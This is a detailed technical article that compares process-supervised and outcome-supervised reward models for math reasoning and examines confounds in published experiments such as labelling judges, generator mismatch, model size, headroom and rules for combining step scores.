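To remove the differences between the training sets, Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models, which resembled GPT-4 in design but were pretrained with about 200 times less compute. Human labels for every condition would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM from the first experiment to generate the labels.

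A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. For each step, the large PRM gave a probability that a human labeller would mark it as wrong. The researchers counted a step as wrong if this probability was above 20%. They call the threshold arbitrary, and set it low because the large PRM was slightly too generous. Each solution then received three kinds of label:

- Step labels: the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to and including the first wrong one.
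- Whole-solution labels: "correct" if the large PRM found no wrong step, and "wrong" otherwise.
- Answer checks: "correct" if the final answer matched the reference.

Here is how that works on four invented solutions of four steps each:

| | Probability that each step is wrong | Final answer | Step labels | Whole-solution label | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 5%, 3%, 4% | right | all correct | correct | correct |
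| B | 2%, 5%, 60%, 8% | wrong | correct, correct, wrong | wrong | wrong |
| C | 2%, 35%, 4%, 3% | right | correct, wrong | wrong | correct |
| D | 3%, 6%, 10%, 5% | wrong | all correct | correct | wrong |

The whole-solution label and the answer check agree on solutions A and B. Solution C is probably a false positive that reaches the right answer by luck after a bad second step, and only the answer check rewards it. Solution D contains a mistake that the large PRM missed, so the answer check is right and both of the large PRM's labels are wrong. Lightman and colleagues give several real examples of such misses, including a solution that undercounts by a factor of two the ways two people can swap balls of the same color.

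The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels, used it to choose among 500 candidate solutions per test problem, and averaged the results over three random seeds. Step labels gave the best results, followed by whole-solution labels and then answer checks. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give exact numbers.

### False positives as bad training labels

The ORM trained on answer checks did worse than the ORM trained on whole-solution labels, which came from another model's assessment of the reasoning. This is surprising at first, because the test also grades solutions by their final answers, so the ORM trained on answer checks learned to predict exactly what the test measures.

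Lightman and colleagues attribute this to false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through a bad step. The large PRM gives better labels for these solutions. An answer check rewards the bad step along with the correct answer, but the same step will usually lead to a wrong answer on other problems.

False positives also do most damage on hard problems. Let $s$ be the share of a generator's solutions that are sound and $f$ the share that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Among the solutions that pass the answer check, the faulty share is

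$$\frac{f}{s+f}$$

If an easy problem has $s = 80\%$ and $f = 2\%$, about 2% of the solutions labeled "correct" are faulty. On a hard problem with $s = 2\%$ and the same rate of lucky answers, half of them are faulty, so the positive labels are unreliable.

Training an ORM and a PRM on labels from the large PRM tests the effect of label detail. The large PRM labels the same solutions for both, but the ORM's labels show only whether a solution contains a mistake, while the PRM's labels also show where it is. Lightman and colleagues consider this the more relevant comparison because they think that MATH overstates the problem of false positives and that the problem may be less severe in other domains.

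The gap between step labels and answer checks is larger than the gap between step labels and whole-solution labels, because it also includes the damage from false positives. The difference between whole-solution labels and answer checks roughly measures that damage, minus any harm from the large PRM's mistakes. A paper that reports only the gap between step labels and answer checks therefore overstates the benefit of locating mistakes.

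### What the small-scale experiment leaves unmatched

Lightman and colleagues write that the three series of reward models differ only in their supervision. The series do use the same training solutions, but several other things differ or may differ.

One confound is the judge, a large PRM trained on about 800,000 human step labels. Every label it gives, even one for a whole solution, depends on that human labelling, whereas an answer check does not. The experiment therefore estimates how well step labels work once a good judge of steps exists, and leaves out the labelling needed to train one. The judge may also have been unusually accurate here. If the small models trained on the same 12,000 problems, it was labelling new solutions to problems it had already seen in training. On the other hand, it was trained on the large generator's solutions and was now grading those of a much weaker model,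 which could have made it less accurate.

The judge's errors also don't hurt both of its labels equally. Suppose it wrongly flags a sound step 3% of the time, independently at each step (an invented figure). Each step label on a sound solution then has a 3% chance of being wrong. But a single false alarm is enough to turn the whole-solution label to "wrong", and for a sound ten-step solution this happens with probability

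$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

With the same judge and the same solutions, the ORM would learn from much noisier labels on correct solutions than the PRM would. How much this matters depends on the large PRM's real error rate, which the paper doesn't give. Still, some of the gap between step labels and whole-solution labels could come from how the researchers built the whole-solution labels. A judge trained to grade whole solutions might have produced a stronger baseline.

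The ORM and PRM are also trained differently, according to the paper's appendices. The ORM makes a prediction at every token of a solution, always with the same target, while the PRM makes a prediction only at the end of each labelled step. For example, if a solution has six steps and 180 tokens, and its first mistake is in step 5, the ORM gets 180 targets, all "wrong", including those in the four correct steps. The PRM gets five targets, four "correct" and one "wrong". At the first token, the ORM can at best guess how often the generator solves the problem. Part of its training therefore goes into predicting difficulty, which doesn't help in choosing between solutions to the same problem.

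The ORMs made one pass through their training data, while the PRMs made two. Lightman and colleagues found that a second pass improved the PRM on smaller datasets and mattered less on larger ones. They don't report how a second pass would affect an ORM.

The appendices describe these recipes in general terms, with no exception for the small models, so they presumably apply to the small-scale experiment too. If so, the second pass might inflate the PRM's lead where there are only a few solutions per problem, but it's less likely to explain the lead at 200 per problem. The target placement could have widened or narrowed the gap. Training an ORM for two passes with targets only at the ends of steps would have shown how much the recipes matter. I'd guess they account for a small part of the gap.

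### How much active selection is worth

The small-scale experiment had a fourth series, a PRM trained on actively selected solutions. Lightman and colleagues first trained a small selector model on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. Of the solutions they kept, 80% were the wrong-answer solutions the selector rated highest, and the other 20% were the highest-rated of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong. The large PRM labelled the steps of these solutions, as before.

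*Let's Verify Step by Step* estimates a 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency from selecting solutions, based on the slopes of the lines fitted to the two PRM series. By this estimate, ten selected solutions per problem are as useful for training as about 26 random ones.

If two teams train identical PRMs with identical labels on ten solutions per problem, and only one team selects its solutions, that team's model will do better even though both use the same kind of supervision. If the team that doesn't select trains an ORM instead, the same gap appears and looks like an advantage of step labels. In the small-scale plot, the fair comparison is between the ORMs and the PRM trained on random solutions. The PRM with active selection scores highest, but it differs from the ORMs in both supervision and solution selection. The experiment has no ORM with active selection, so it doesn't show whether a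 selection method designed for ORMs would help them as much.

The 2.6 figure allows a rough check on the large-scale result. The large PRM had 6.25 solutions per problem. Multiplying by 2.6 gives the equivalent of about 16 random solutions, far fewer than the ORM's 100. By this estimate, the ORM had the better training set overall but still performed worse, which suggests that selection alone didn't produce the PRM's lead.

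The check is only rough, because Lightman and colleagues retrained the selecting model in every round at large scale. When they tried this at small scale, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the results were no better. They never measured the gain at large scale because it would have been too expensive. An ORM may also gain little from more than a few dozen solutions per problem, in which case its larger dataset helped it less than its size suggests.

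The number of labelled solutions doesn't include all the work that active selection requires. At small scale, the researchers generated 1,000 solutions per problem and checked each one's final answer, whether they kept 10 solutions or 200. So the PRM with active selection also depends on answer checks, and uses more of them than an ORM trained on 200 solutions per problem. The method wouldn't work as described in a domain with no answer key.

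Active selection also runs short of suitable solutions when it has to choose many per problem. At 200 solutions per problem, the PRM with active selection fell slightly below its trend, and Lightman and colleagues suspect that taking 200 out of 1,000 left too little variety. The method calls for 160 wrong-answer solutions at that size. If the generator solves a problem 80% of the time, there are only 200 wrong answers to choose from, so most of them are selected whether or not they are convincing.

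### What theory predicts for matched solutions

With the solutions matched, step labels still won. A theoretical result from 2025 appears to say they shouldn't have much of an advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study the question as a problem in reinforcement learning, where a *policy* (here, a generator) takes a series of actions and collects rewards. At step $h$ the policy is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. Process data records the reward at every step. Outcome data records only the total over all $H$ steps:

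$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^*(s_h, a_h)$$

Their method uses least squares to find the step-reward function whose totals best fit the recorded totals. To see why this can work, suppose a problem has two steps, with options a and b for step 1 and options c and d for step 2. The totals are 0.9 for a then c, 0.5 for a then d, 0.6 for b then c, and 0.2 for b then d. From these totals alone, we can tell that a is worth 0.3 more than b and that c is worth 0.4 more than d. We can't tell how to split the 0.9 between a and c, but the split doesn't affect which option is better at either step.

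Jia and colleagues prove a general version. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average according to the fitted rewards. With $n$ recorded solutions, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the policy that produced the data did. If $\pi$ takes an action in a state where the data never includes it, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

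Learning from process data also requires a number of solutions proportional to $C$ in the worst case, so outcome data is harder to learn from by at most a factor that grows as a power of $H$. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice "likely stems from algorithmic limitations rather than inherent statistical difficulties".

This bound doesn't imply that a PRM and an ORM trained on the same 200 solutions per problem will perform equally well. Solving it for $n$ gives a number of solutions proportional to $H^3$, which is 216 for six steps and 1,000 for ten. These factors are upper limits on what outcome data might need, and the real penalty could be much smaller. Under the theorem's assumptions, the penalty can't grow exponentially with the number of steps.

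Those assumptions fit mathematics problems unevenly:

- The outcome must be the sum of the step rewards. In the fraction problem at the start, marking sound steps 1 and unsound ones 0 gives a total of at least 4, while the answer check gives 0. One could make the sum work by giving all the reward to the final step, but then process data would contain nothing that the answer check doesn't. A false positive breaks the assumption outright, because the outcome label is 1 in spite of a bad step.
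- The reward for a step must depend only on the current state and action. For a language model, the natural state is the whole text so far. In the two-step example, c after a and c after b then become different situations with separate rewards. That leaves six unknown rewards and four totals, and the step rewards are no longer recoverable from the totals alone.
- The data must cover what the policy does. When the state is the whole text, Jia and colleagues note, covering states essentially means covering entire solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a certain step at each of ten points, it is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to write that whole solution. The theorem still holds, but it promises little for either kind of data.
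- The true reward function must be among those under consideration, and the solutions must be independent samples from one fixed policy.

Coverage is less of a concern for reranking. A solution is at most 500 times as likely to be chosen from 500 candidates as to be sampled in a single draw, so $C$ is at most 500 if the training solutions are random samples from the same generator. The matched solutions in the small-scale experiment meet this condition. The bound doesn't apply to solutions selected for their wrong answers, which include very few of the correct solutions that a good reranker would choose. This is a second reason, besides the distorted labels, not to train an ORM on the PRM's selected set.

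The theorem does suggest an experiment, because it concerns a reward model whose step scores add up to the outcome, while Lightman and colleagues trained their ORMs to predict the outcome directly at every token. The two-model reward of Yuan and colleagues has the additive form. Comparing it with a PRM and an ordinary ORM on matched solutions would show whether the usual way of training ORMs accounts for part of the PRM's lead.

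*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same three authors and Fan Chen, shows that outcome data can also be far worse than step data. It considers a learner that chooses its own attempts instead of studying a fixed set. Under good coverage, outcome feedback is again almost as efficient as step feedback. But the paper also constructs a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown parameters. With step rewards, a learner needs on the order of $d^2$ attempts to reach a given accuracy. With only the total reward, the number grows exponentially in $d$. At $d = 20$, ignoring constants, that is 400 attempts against about 485 million.

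The two results are compatible because they measure difficulty differently. Where coverage is good, totals are nearly as informative as step rewards. In the two-step family, step rewards let the learner exploit the known form of the reward function, which totals obscure. Reward models for mathematics also depend on such structure, since they have to recognise the same mistake in new texts. Neither theorem shows how much of that structure a model can still learn when only the final answer is labelled, so for now the evidence on matched solutions has to come from experiments.

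## Solution generators and base models

The other language models in an experiment can confound a comparison between two reward models, even if both learn from the same solutions. One model writes the training solutions, another may write the candidate solutions at test time, and a third is trained to become the reward model. In experiments that train the generator, the two arms may also start from different models, as they do in the DeepMind study's best-known comparison.

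### Generators with different starting points

The two generators that Uesato and colleagues trained without a reward model had similar answer error but very different trace error. The outcome-supervised generator started as a base model prompted with five worked examples (few-shot prompting). It wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those with correct final answers, and repeated the cycle up to five times. The researchers call this method final-answer reinforcement learning. The process-supervised generator was the same base model after supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

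These two generators differ in several ways at once. The prompted model saw five human solutions and then trained on its own filtered solutions over several rounds, while the fine-tuned model trained on more than 7,000 human solutions for a little over two passes. The researchers also chose the best of the five reinforcement-learning rounds by final-answer error on the test set, but stopped fine-tuning when error on separate validation problems began to rise. Selecting on the test set probably makes the outcome-supervised generator look slightly better than it is.

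The same study includes a generator that starts from the fine-tuned model and then goes through final-answer reinforcement learning. Adding it, and the prompted model before any training, gives four combinations. All of them use majority voting over 96 solutions:

| Starting point | Answer error before RL | Answer error after RL | Trace error before RL | Trace error after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
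| Five worked examples in the prompt | 41.5% | 23.5% | not measured | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 22.3% | 20.2% | 11.4% | 12.1% |

The bottom row isolates the effect of adding answer-checked training to a model already trained on human solutions. Answer error fell by 2.1 points. Trace error rose by 0.7 points, which Uesato and colleagues say isn't statistically significant. The row doesn't compare outcome supervision with process supervision, because the final model was trained with both.

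The two "after RL" columns give a rough estimate of what the human solutions contribute when both models also get answer-checked training. By this estimate, the solutions cut answer error by 3.3 points and trace error by 7.7. The two original generators have similar answer error (23.5% and 22.3%) because two larger effects partly cancel. The human solutions lower the process-supervised generator's answer error by 3.3 points, while skipping reinforcement learning raises it by 2.1. For trace error, 7.7 points of the 8.4-point gap between the original generators are associated with the starting point and only 0.7 with the reinforcement learning.

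The estimate is rough because the two versions of reinforcement learning differed. With the prompted start, the researchers trained on every solution that reached the right answer and retrained from the base model each round. With the fine-tuned start, they kept one random correct solution per problem, accumulated these across rounds, and restarted from the fine-tuned weights. They didn't accumulate solutions in the prompted version because its early solutions contained many reasoning errors that they didn't want the model to imitate.

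The trace errors are also uncertain. The prompted-start generator has 7.9% trace error if only mistakes marked by both annotators count, and 31.7% if one annotator's mark is enough. For the fine-tuned start, the range is 4.6% to 19.6%.

The results suggest that answer-checked training doesn't by itself produce bad reasoning, at least in grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues write that the best trace error of any model trained directly on answer checks was 12.4%, but their own results include a lower figure of 3.7%. The 3.7% came from the generator that started from human solutions and used an ORM to choose among its answers, while the 12.4% came from the generator that started from a prompt. The ORMs also differed, since the researchers built the first generator's ORM from the fine-tuned weights and the second's from the base model.

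The way answers are produced can also change which generator looks better. When each model wrote a single solution by always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding), the outcome-supervised generator had 36.4% error and the process-supervised one 41.1%. Majority voting reversed the order by helping the process-supervised generator much more, perhaps because that model's wrong answers were more scattered.

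### Training on one generator's solutions and testing on another's

Experiments with reward models usually avoid this problem by giving both arms the same test candidates. But a reward model learns from solutions with a particular style and particular mistakes, and the test candidates may come from a model that writes differently.

*Math-Shepherd* has a useful set of results here. Wang and colleagues tested their PRM, which learned from Monte Carlo step labels, on solutions from three generators fine-tuned on the same mathematics data. Each generator wrote 256 candidates per problem for MATH500, the 500-problem MATH test set that Lightman and colleagues also used:

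| Generator | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM's lead over ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% | 4.1 points |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% | 2.3 points |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% | 1.7 points |

Both reward models used LLemma-34B as their base and were trained on the same pool of about 270,000 solutions, so differences in base model or training solutions can't explain one model's lead over the other.

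With the same reward models, the lead for step labels falls from about 20 problems out of 500 when LLaMA2-70B generates the solutions to about 8 when DeepSeek-67B does. A paper that tested only LLaMA2-70B would therefore report a clear win for step labels instead of the small one it would find with DeepSeek-67B.

The training solutions came from smaller models, not from any of the three generators. Every row in the table therefore has a mismatch between training and test generators, and there is no matched row to show how much this matters. The three generators also differ in family, size and strength, so the table can't show which of these differences made the lead shrink.

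Wang and colleagues make a closer comparison using a single generator, Mistral-7B, before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, the PRM scored 37.3% on MATH500 and the ORM 36.4%. After it, the PRM scored 41.1% and the ORM 41.3%, both below majority voting at 42.3%. Their explanation is that the original reward models weren't good enough for the improved generator. It is also possible that the generator's remaining mistakes were the ones the PRM was worst at spotting, because the reinforcement learning had rewarded solutions that the PRM scored highly.

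A mismatch can also distort comparisons between sources of step labels. On MATH, Wang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on their automatic labels did better than one trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset. This result does not establish that automatic labels are as good as human ones, because a GPT-4 model wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while the candidates in this test came from fine-tuned LLaMA models. The automatic dataset was also four times as large. Wang and colleagues name both differences as likely causes and say that a proper comparison of human and automatic labels is still to be done.

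#### The entropy-regularized PRM

The later paper *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied both the source of the training solutions and the test generator. One set of training solutions came from a Mistral-7B model and another from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Each set had about 260,000 solutions and 1.5 million step labels, and each generator also wrote the completions used to label its own steps.

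Their new label is a compromise between the hard and soft Monte Carlo labels. If $r_j$ is 1 when completion $j$ reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, the label for a step with $M$ completions is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\eta r_j}\right)$$

If 4 of 16 completions are correct, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The new label is about 0.48 at $\eta = 2$, the value used for the Mistral data, and 0.86 at $\eta = 10$, the value used for the DeepSeek data. The best $\eta$ varies by dataset. The published comparison of $\eta$ values uses the test problems, so some of this label's advantage may come from tuning. Hard labels have no such setting and are the fairer match for the ORM.

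All the reward models in the table below started from Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are for MATH500 with 64 candidates per problem:

| Training solutions from | Test candidates from | Single sample | ORM | PRM, hard labels | PRM, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 29.4% | 39.3% | 40.1% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 42.8% | 51.5% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
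| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 53.4% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | not reported | 68.8% | 70.4% |

The hard-label PRM leads the ORM by 0.8 and 1.6 points when the training and test generators match, and by 2.2 points in the third row, where they don't. Most of the extra lead comes from the ORM's score falling from 55.0% with 32 candidates to 53.4% with 64. On GSM8K, the same mismatched ORM scored 88.1% with 64 candidates, no better than a single sample. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that ORMs are unstable on unfamiliar solutions. If so, testing on a mismatched generator would exaggerate the advantage of step labels.

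The evidence for that is thin. Zhang and colleagues tested 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 candidates, and across all five the hard-label PRM led by an average of 0.6 and 1.4 points in the matched rows and 0.4 in the mismatched one. With four candidates, the mismatched ORM was 0.8 points ahead. The fall from 32 to 64 candidates amounts to eight problems, and the paper reports standard deviations for the matched results but not for the mismatched ones.

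No test generator in the grid appears with both sets of training solutions, so moving from a matched row to a mismatched one also changes the test generator. Measuring the effect of a mismatch would require testing Mistral-trained and DeepSeek-trained reward models on the same candidates, with an ORM and a PRM from each set.

Zhang and colleagues point out a further problem specific to Monte Carlo labels. If a correct step leads to a difficult integral, a weak model might fail to finish the solution in all 16 attempts, so the step gets a label of 0 even though a stronger model could usually finish it. The PRM then learns to give a correct step a low score. Because the label depends on the model that tried to complete the solution as well as on the step, it goes out of date when the generator improves. Answer checks and human step labels don't depend on a completer. A mismatch should therefore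 hurt the PRM more than the ORM, but the 64-candidate results suggest the opposite.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests a wider range of generators than earlier work. It compares reward models on MATH500 using six generators from the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and averages over five candidate counts from 8 to 128. Its method, which combines step-level and final-answer supervision, had the highest average. Averaging this way reduces the influence of any one generator or candidate count on the result. The separate results are still useful, because averaging Wang and colleagues' three leads would give 2.7 points and hide that the lead shrank.

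### Reward models of different sizes

The reward model's own base model can matter more than the kind of label it learns from. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs of three sizes on the Mistral solutions, though they trained an ORM only at the largest size. These are the scores with 64 candidates from the Mistral generator, using hard labels for the PRMs:

| Reward model | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
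| PRM, 1 billion parameters | 35.9% | 83.9% |
| PRM, 3 billion parameters | 41.1% | 84.8% |
| PRM, 8 billion parameters | 40.1% | 89.1% |
| ORM, 8 billion parameters | 39.3% | 88.1% |

At 8 billion parameters, the PRM beats the ORM by about one point on each test. But the 8-billion-parameter ORM beats the 1-billion-parameter PRM by 3.4 points on MATH500 and 4.2 on GSM8K, so a team that compared only those two models might conclude that final-answer labels work better. Comparing a larger PRM with a smaller ORM could likewise exaggerate the benefit of step-level labels.

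A larger PRM isn't always stronger. The 3-billion-parameter PRM did slightly better on MATH500 than the 8-billion-parameter one but much worse on GSM8K. The size comparison is also confounded, because the two smaller models started from instruction-tuned versions while the largest started from a base model.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the format of the score affects accuracy. Their main PRMs predict a special token after each step. When they trained the 8-billion model to output a number directly instead, the hard-label PRM's score on MATH500 fell from 40.1% to 36.4%, a larger difference than that between the PRM and the ORM. Experimenters comparing labels should therefore match the output format as well as the base model.

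In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, a 2026 conference paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained process reward models from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. With the generator fixed, accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly with size among the smaller models and more slowly among the larger ones. They describe this as diminishing returns.

A mismatch in size should distort a comparison more between small models than between large ones, because a modest increase in parameters greatly improves the accuracy of a small model. Chen and colleagues studied only PRMs, so their curve doesn't show whether ORMs improve at the same rate. If ORMs need to be larger to learn which steps are sound without step labels, a comparison at 1 billion parameters could favor step labels more than one at 70 billion would.

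Training time adds a similar problem. In the same study, accuracy stayed flat early in training, jumped, and then rose gradually. Two reward models trained for the same number of steps could therefore look very different if only one has passed the jump. Comparing them at several training lengths would show whether this has happened.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that the PRM beat the ORM at each size when the reward model and generator were equally large. A 70-billion-parameter reward model greatly improved the results of a 7-billion generator, but a 7-billion reward model made a 70-billion generator do worse than majority voting. With the small reward model, accuracy also tended to fall as the number of candidates grew. If a PRM and an ORM are both too weak for the generator they are judging, a near tie between them is little evidence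 that the two kinds of supervision work equally well.

### How much room the generator leaves

A reward model that picks among finished solutions can't write a correct one. Suppose the generator solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt and writes $N$ independent solutions. The chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The probability that at least one of the $N$ candidates has the right answer, averaged over the test problems, is a ceiling on the accuracy of any reranker. Chen and colleagues measure this as *pass@N*, the share of problems with at least one such candidate.

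Reranking with a reward model is useful only if it beats majority voting. If the correct answer is the most common one, majority voting finds it without a reward model. The *headroom* is the difference between pass@N and the accuracy of majority voting. It comes from problems where at least one candidate solution is correct but the correct answer isn't the most common.

For an invented example, take five candidates per problem and suppose that all wrong solutions to a problem give the same wrong answer. Majority voting then succeeds when at least three of the five are correct. A weak generator solves every problem 30% of the time, and a strong one solves every problem 90% of the time:

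| | Weak generator ($p$ = 30%) | Strong generator ($p$ = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct solution | 83.2% | over 99.9% |
| Majority voting correct | 16.3% | 99.1% |
| Headroom | 66.9 points | 0.9 points |

Suppose that a PRM captures 60% of the headroom and an ORM captures 50% with either generator. With the weak generator, the PRM leads by 6.7 points, or about 33 problems out of 500. With the strong one, it leads by less than 0.1 points, or less than one problem. The PRM is equally good relative to the ORM in both experiments, but the second would almost certainly show a tie.

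Headroom can also be small because the generator is too weak. If each candidate has a $p$ = 1% chance of being correct, only 4.9% of problems have a correct solution among five candidates, so no reward model can gain more than 4.9 points. With 100 candidates, the share rises to 63.4%, but majority voting still fails almost every time. This may partly explain why gaps between reward models sometimes grow with the number of candidates, though the reward model then has to find one good solution among about a hundred.

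The assumption about wrong answers usually overstates the headroom. If every wrong solution gave a different answer, majority voting would need only two correct solutions out of five, and the weak generator's headroom would fall from 66.9 points to about 29. Real test sets also mix easy and hard problems, so a strong generator typically has more headroom than the 0.9 points here, concentrated on the problems it rarely solves.

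The DeepMind results show the pattern in real data. Using an ORM instead of majority voting to choose the answer cut error by 13.7 points for the prompted model (from 41.5% to 27.8%), 7.5 points for the fine-tuned model, and 6.0 points for the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning. In each case, the ORM removed between 30% and 34% of the errors that majority voting left, so the differences in points mostly reflect how many errors there were to fix.

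Zhang and colleagues found that reranking helped less with the stronger generators. Their best PRM improved on a single sample by 11.9 and 10.7 points in the matched rows of the grid, and by 6.0 and 4.2 points in the mismatched ones. They attribute the smaller gains to training the PRM on solutions from weaker models, but part of the difference is that the stronger generators made fewer mistakes and so had less room to improve. The PRM removed 17% and 19% of a single sample's errors in the matched rows, and 12% in both mismatched rows. A real mismatch penalty could explain this remaining gap, though the strong generators' remaining errors may also have been on problems where no candidate was correct.

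It is unclear whether headroom explains the shrinking lead in *Math-Shepherd*. With stronger generators, the PRM's lead over majority voting on MATH500 fell by more than half, but the share of problems that majority voting got wrong fell only from 60.6% to 54.6%. Headroom could account for the rest of the drop only if the stronger generators' failures were mostly on problems they never solved in 256 attempts. Reporting each generator's pass@256 would settle this.

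On GSM8K, the size of the PRM's lead didn't follow the strength of the generator. LLemma-34B had the lowest majority-vote accuracy, 82.6%, but the PRM's lead with it was 0.9 points, between 1.4 for LLaMA2-70B and 0.7 for DeepSeek-67B.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the PRM's lead over the ORM is larger on MATH than on GSM8K in percentage points, but smaller as a share of the ORM's errors. With LLaMA2-70B as the generator, the ORM got 8.2% of GSM8K problems wrong and the PRM cut that by 1.4 points, or 17%. On MATH500, the ORM got 59.6% wrong and the PRM cut that by 4.1 points, or 7%. The PRM also removed a larger share of errors on GSM8K with the other two generators. The two datasets used different reward models, with 70 billion parameters for GSM8K and 34 billion for MATH. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PRM has a greater advantage on MATH and suggest that this is because GSM8K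 solutions need fewer steps, but the larger lead in points isn't good evidence that step labels become more useful as problems get harder.

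## Scoring and reranking candidate solutions

An experimenter using a PRM has to combine its step scores into one score per candidate solution, and a bad rule for combining them can hide the benefit of good step labels. The number of candidates, the baseline and the measure of success affect the results for both kinds of reward model, and each can change which one performs better in the comparison.

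### Combining step scores

Suppose the generator writes $N$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a problem, solution $y_i$ has $T_i$ steps, and the PRM gives step $t$ of that solution a score $p_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1. Three rules are common:

$$S_{\text{product}}(y_i) = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} p_{i,t}, \qquad S_{\text{min}}(y_i) = \min_t \, p_{i,t}, \qquad S_{\text{last}}(y_i) = p_{i,T_i}$$

Lightman and colleagues rate a solution by the product of its step scores, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. Taking the minimum instead rates a solution by its lowest-scoring step, and the last-step rule uses only the final step's score.

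Multiplying step scores favors short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a 5-step solution gets $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ and a 15-step solution gets $0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$. A 5-step solution with four steps at 0.95 and a doubtful one at 0.60 gets 0.49, so it ranks above the 15-step solution, which has no doubtful steps. Using the minimum step score reverses this ranking, because the 15-step solution gets 0.95 and the 5-step solution gets 0.60.

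Multiplying step scores penalizes longer solutions. This is appropriate if the scores are accurate probabilities, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. It is a flaw if the process reward model (PRM) simply tends to output 0.95 for an unremarkable sound step. Taking the minimum step score also has a length bias, though a milder one. If a PRM wrongly scores a sound step below 0.5 one time in fifty, this will happen at least once in about 10% of sound 5-step solutions and 26% of sound 15-step ones.

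Lightman and colleagues had a second decision to make, because their annotators could mark a step as neutral. They tried counting neutral steps as good and as bad, with both the product and the minimum, and measured accuracy with 1,860 candidates per problem:

| | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst scoring rules differ by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. The worst is still 5 points ahead of the ORM's 72.4%, so the choice of rule doesn't explain the PRM's lead in that experiment. The rest of the paper uses the best rule, which may inflate the PRM's results very slightly, because four rules were tried for the PRM on the test problems and only one for the ORM.

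### Reranking, voting and weighted voting

Reward-weighted voting is a compromise between plain reranking and majority voting. It adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach each answer and keeps the answer with the highest total. Writing $a_i$ for the final answer of $y_i$, and $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ for a quantity that is 1 when solution $i$ reaches answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, the three rules are:

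$$\text{reranking: } \arg\max_{y_i} S(y_i)$$

$$\text{majority voting: } \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

$$\text{weighted voting: } \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} S(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

They can give three different answers from the same candidates and the same scores. Here are six invented attempts at the fraction problem from the start, whose answer is 14:

| Final answer | Scores of the solutions that reach it | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
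|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 14 | 0.60, 0.55 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In this example, majority voting picks 7, reranking picks 21, and only weighted voting picks the correct answer. Weighted voting protects against a single solution that the reward model overrates. It also uses some of the information in the vote, so a weak reward model looks better than it does under plain reranking, and two reward models look more alike.

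Experiments differ in whether they use weighted voting or plain reranking. Uesato and colleagues weighted votes by the reward model's scores. Lightman and colleagues tried this with their PRM, saw no noticeable improvement, and reported results from plain reranking. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted voting for what it calls best-of-N, so its numbers aren't comparable with plain best-of-N numbers from other papers.

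Majority voting is a strong baseline, and leaving it out can make a useless reward model look useful. On the recent exams that Lightman and colleagues tested, the ORM's small overall lead over majority voting came entirely from the AMC competition problems, where the ORM scored 49.1% and voting 32.8%. The ORM trailed voting by 3 to 11 points on each of the three Advanced Placement exams (calculus, chemistry and physics). The PRM beat voting on all four exams.

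### The number of candidates

In the OpenAI experiment, the PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates, so the size of the reported advantage depends on how many the experimenter samples. A theorem by Agrawal and colleagues helps explain why the lead can grow even when the reward models are held fixed.

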